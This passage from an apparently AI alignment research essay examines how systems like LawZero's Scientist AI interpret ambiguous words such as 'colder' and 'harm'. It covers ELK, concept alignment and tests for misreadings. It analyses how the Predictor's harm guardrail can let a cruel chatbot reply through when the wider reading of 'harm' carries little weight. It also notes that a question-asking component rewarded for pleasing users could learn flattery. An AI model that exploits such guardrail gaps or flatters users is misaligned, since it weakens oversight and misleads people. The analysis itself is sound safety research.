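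The railing is a different kind of case. Christiano and colleagues deliberately consider only clear-cut questions, such as whether a diamond is in a room. They suggest that the right translation might seem obviously correct once someone found it. But "colder" has two translations that could each seem obviously correct, and a direct translator could use the wrong one without copying human mistakes or hiding anything. Christiano and colleagues also count an AI as understanding a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the terms mean. This ability shows that the AI has the information it needs, but as with the historian, it doesn't show that the AI uses this information when it answers.

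LawZero's design deals with part of the problem. Its latent variables are sentences, so people can ask whether X is true instead of what someone would say about X. This should favour the translator over the simulator. The Explainer must also state the considerations it relies on, and the Predictor's probabilities for those statements feed into the final answer. An explanation that only sounds good should lead to inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. Bengio and colleagues accept that this doesn't cover anything the system can't put into words.

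Asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio (2025) said in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the latent variables might drift from their intended meanings. He had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the variables match what an ordinary language model would say. This test would show whether "colder" had come to mean something bizarre. But if it required agreement on every claim, it would also penalise the Predictor for being right where people are wrong.

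### Concepts before values

A system that misunderstands a word can follow a rule that everyone accepts and still do something nobody wanted. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can hope to share values. They mention an image classifier that learned to apply "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. They also describe young children who think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. Such a child and an adult may both want to share juice equally and still disagree about what is fair.

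Rane and colleagues hope for AI systems that people can talk to as they talk to one another. They think this requires a shared conceptual structure, because Quine's rabbit shows that using the same words isn't enough. But interpretation may not require a shared structure, since the adult can work out how the child sees the glasses without seeing them that way. A world model could keep whichever concepts predict best, as long as it could also express the speaker's concepts and used those to decide what a statement meant.

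Concepts can't always come first, either, because what "harm" covers, like what "weed" covers, probably depends on what people want. "Harm" is especially important for LawZero because the Predictor also acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of a harmful event the designers have described in words. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to keep several readings of the description open, so that a danger under any plausible reading makes the system more cautious.

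Suppose the Predictor is checking a chatbot's replies, and the designers have told it to prevent "serious harm to the user". The probability of harm is 1% on either reading if the chatbot stays silent. A cruel reply leaves it at 1% if "harm" means physical injury but raises it to 50% if "harm" includes severe distress. If the Predictor gives the wider reading a weight of 20%, the overall probability rises to

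0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 10.8%,

and the log-odds rise by about 2.5. If it gives the wider reading a weight of only 0.1%, they rise by about 0.05, and the chatbot will probably send the reply.

Keeping readings open therefore protects people only if the right reading has a reasonable weight and there is a safe option. A chatbot about to say something cruel can usually stay silent safely, but neither reading of "colder" is the cautious choice.

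Bengio and colleagues argue that a few misunderstood words wouldn't be dangerous. The harms they have in mind would require many errors in the same direction, and such patterns should be very rare among possible Predictors. But in their theorem, they define errors as departures from the posterior and also use the posterior to decide which Predictors are dangerous. A Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly can therefore count as safe even if the posterior reflects too narrow an interpretation of "harm". They acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior captures the relevant dangers.

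### Ways to use the speakers' ranking

One remedy is to give the system two priors. It could use its preference for short descriptions to work out how the world is, and a prior learned from human judgements to work out what people mean. If s is a sentence and r is a possible reading of it, then

P(s is true as the speaker meant it) = Σ P(speaker meant r) × P(r is true),

where the sum covers all the readings. This treats what the speaker meant as independent of how things are, which is only roughly right. Xu and Tenenbaum's tree of similarity judgements is a small example of the kind of prior this would need.

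The Scientist AI seems able to use such a prior. The Explainer could propose the statement "By 'colder', A meant *colder to the touch*", and Bengio and colleagues already expect the Predictor to estimate people's thoughts and intentions. "Colder to the touch" needs interpreting too, but it has fewer plausible readings than "colder". Adding human judgements to the data as more communication acts would not be enough, because it would improve the system's predictions of what people say without connecting what they say to "X is true".

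The judgements would also have to come from people like the speaker, and to cover cases in which the readings disagree.

Asking the speaker gives more direct evidence. Rane and colleagues point out that people adjust their understanding of each other's words as they talk, and think AI systems should do the same. A system would need to ask only when the readings gave different answers, so it could answer a question about ice and tea without asking. But nobody can ask Newton what he meant by "mass", and someone who has never wondered why metal feels cold may have no answer until the question suggests one.

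In LawZero's design, the code around the Predictor would have to ask the questions, because the Predictor only returns probabilities and keeps no record of earlier questions. The designers would also have to take care in training any part that chooses the questions, because rewarding it for pleasing users could teach it to tell people what they want to hear, one of the faults LawZero set out to avoid.

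A system could also report an answer for each reading. "They're the same temperature, but the railing will feel colder" is as short as a request for clarification and probably more useful. Reporting every answer gets harder when a statement contains several ambiguous words, since ten words with two readings each have 1,024 combinations, although many of these will usually give the same answer. It also doesn't help much when the system has to act, since a machine told to warm whichever seat is colder must choose a reading or do nothing. And a system can report only the readings it has considered.

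Whichever remedy the designers choose, they will need to test whether it works. Bengio and colleagues propose checking that the Predictor's answers stay the same when someone paraphrases or translates a statement, that they fit the contradictions and implications between statements, and that they distinguish "X" from "someone wrote X". These checks would expose inconsistent interpretation, but a consistent misreading could pass them. For example, whether the Predictor interprets "colder" and "warmer" as both about temperature or both about how things feel to the touch, "The bench is warmer than the railing" gets the same answer as "The railing is colder than the bench", and "The railing is not colder than the bench" gets the opposite one.

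A better test would use cases in which the readings disagree and the facts are not in doubt. The tester could say that the railing and the bench are both at minus two degrees, then ask people and the system whether the railing is colder. The question could be repeated for different purposes, such as choosing a seat or protecting a plant from frost. If the system's answers differed from people's, its better knowledge of temperatures couldn't be the reason, so the most likely explanation would be that it interpreted "colder" differently. The cases of tea, salt water, modified salmon and matching yellow paints could be tested the same way. The system should also predict how much people disagree, since there may be no single human answer for it to match.

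But testers can check only for readings they have thought of. A system with better science than ours might take "harm" to mean something that matches our use of the word in every case we have considered but differs in others, and we wouldn't know where to look for the difference. Examining the network might reveal unfamiliar ideas, as it did with AlphaZero. But researchers could check those ideas against AlphaZero's moves, and we have no comparable way to check what a person meant.
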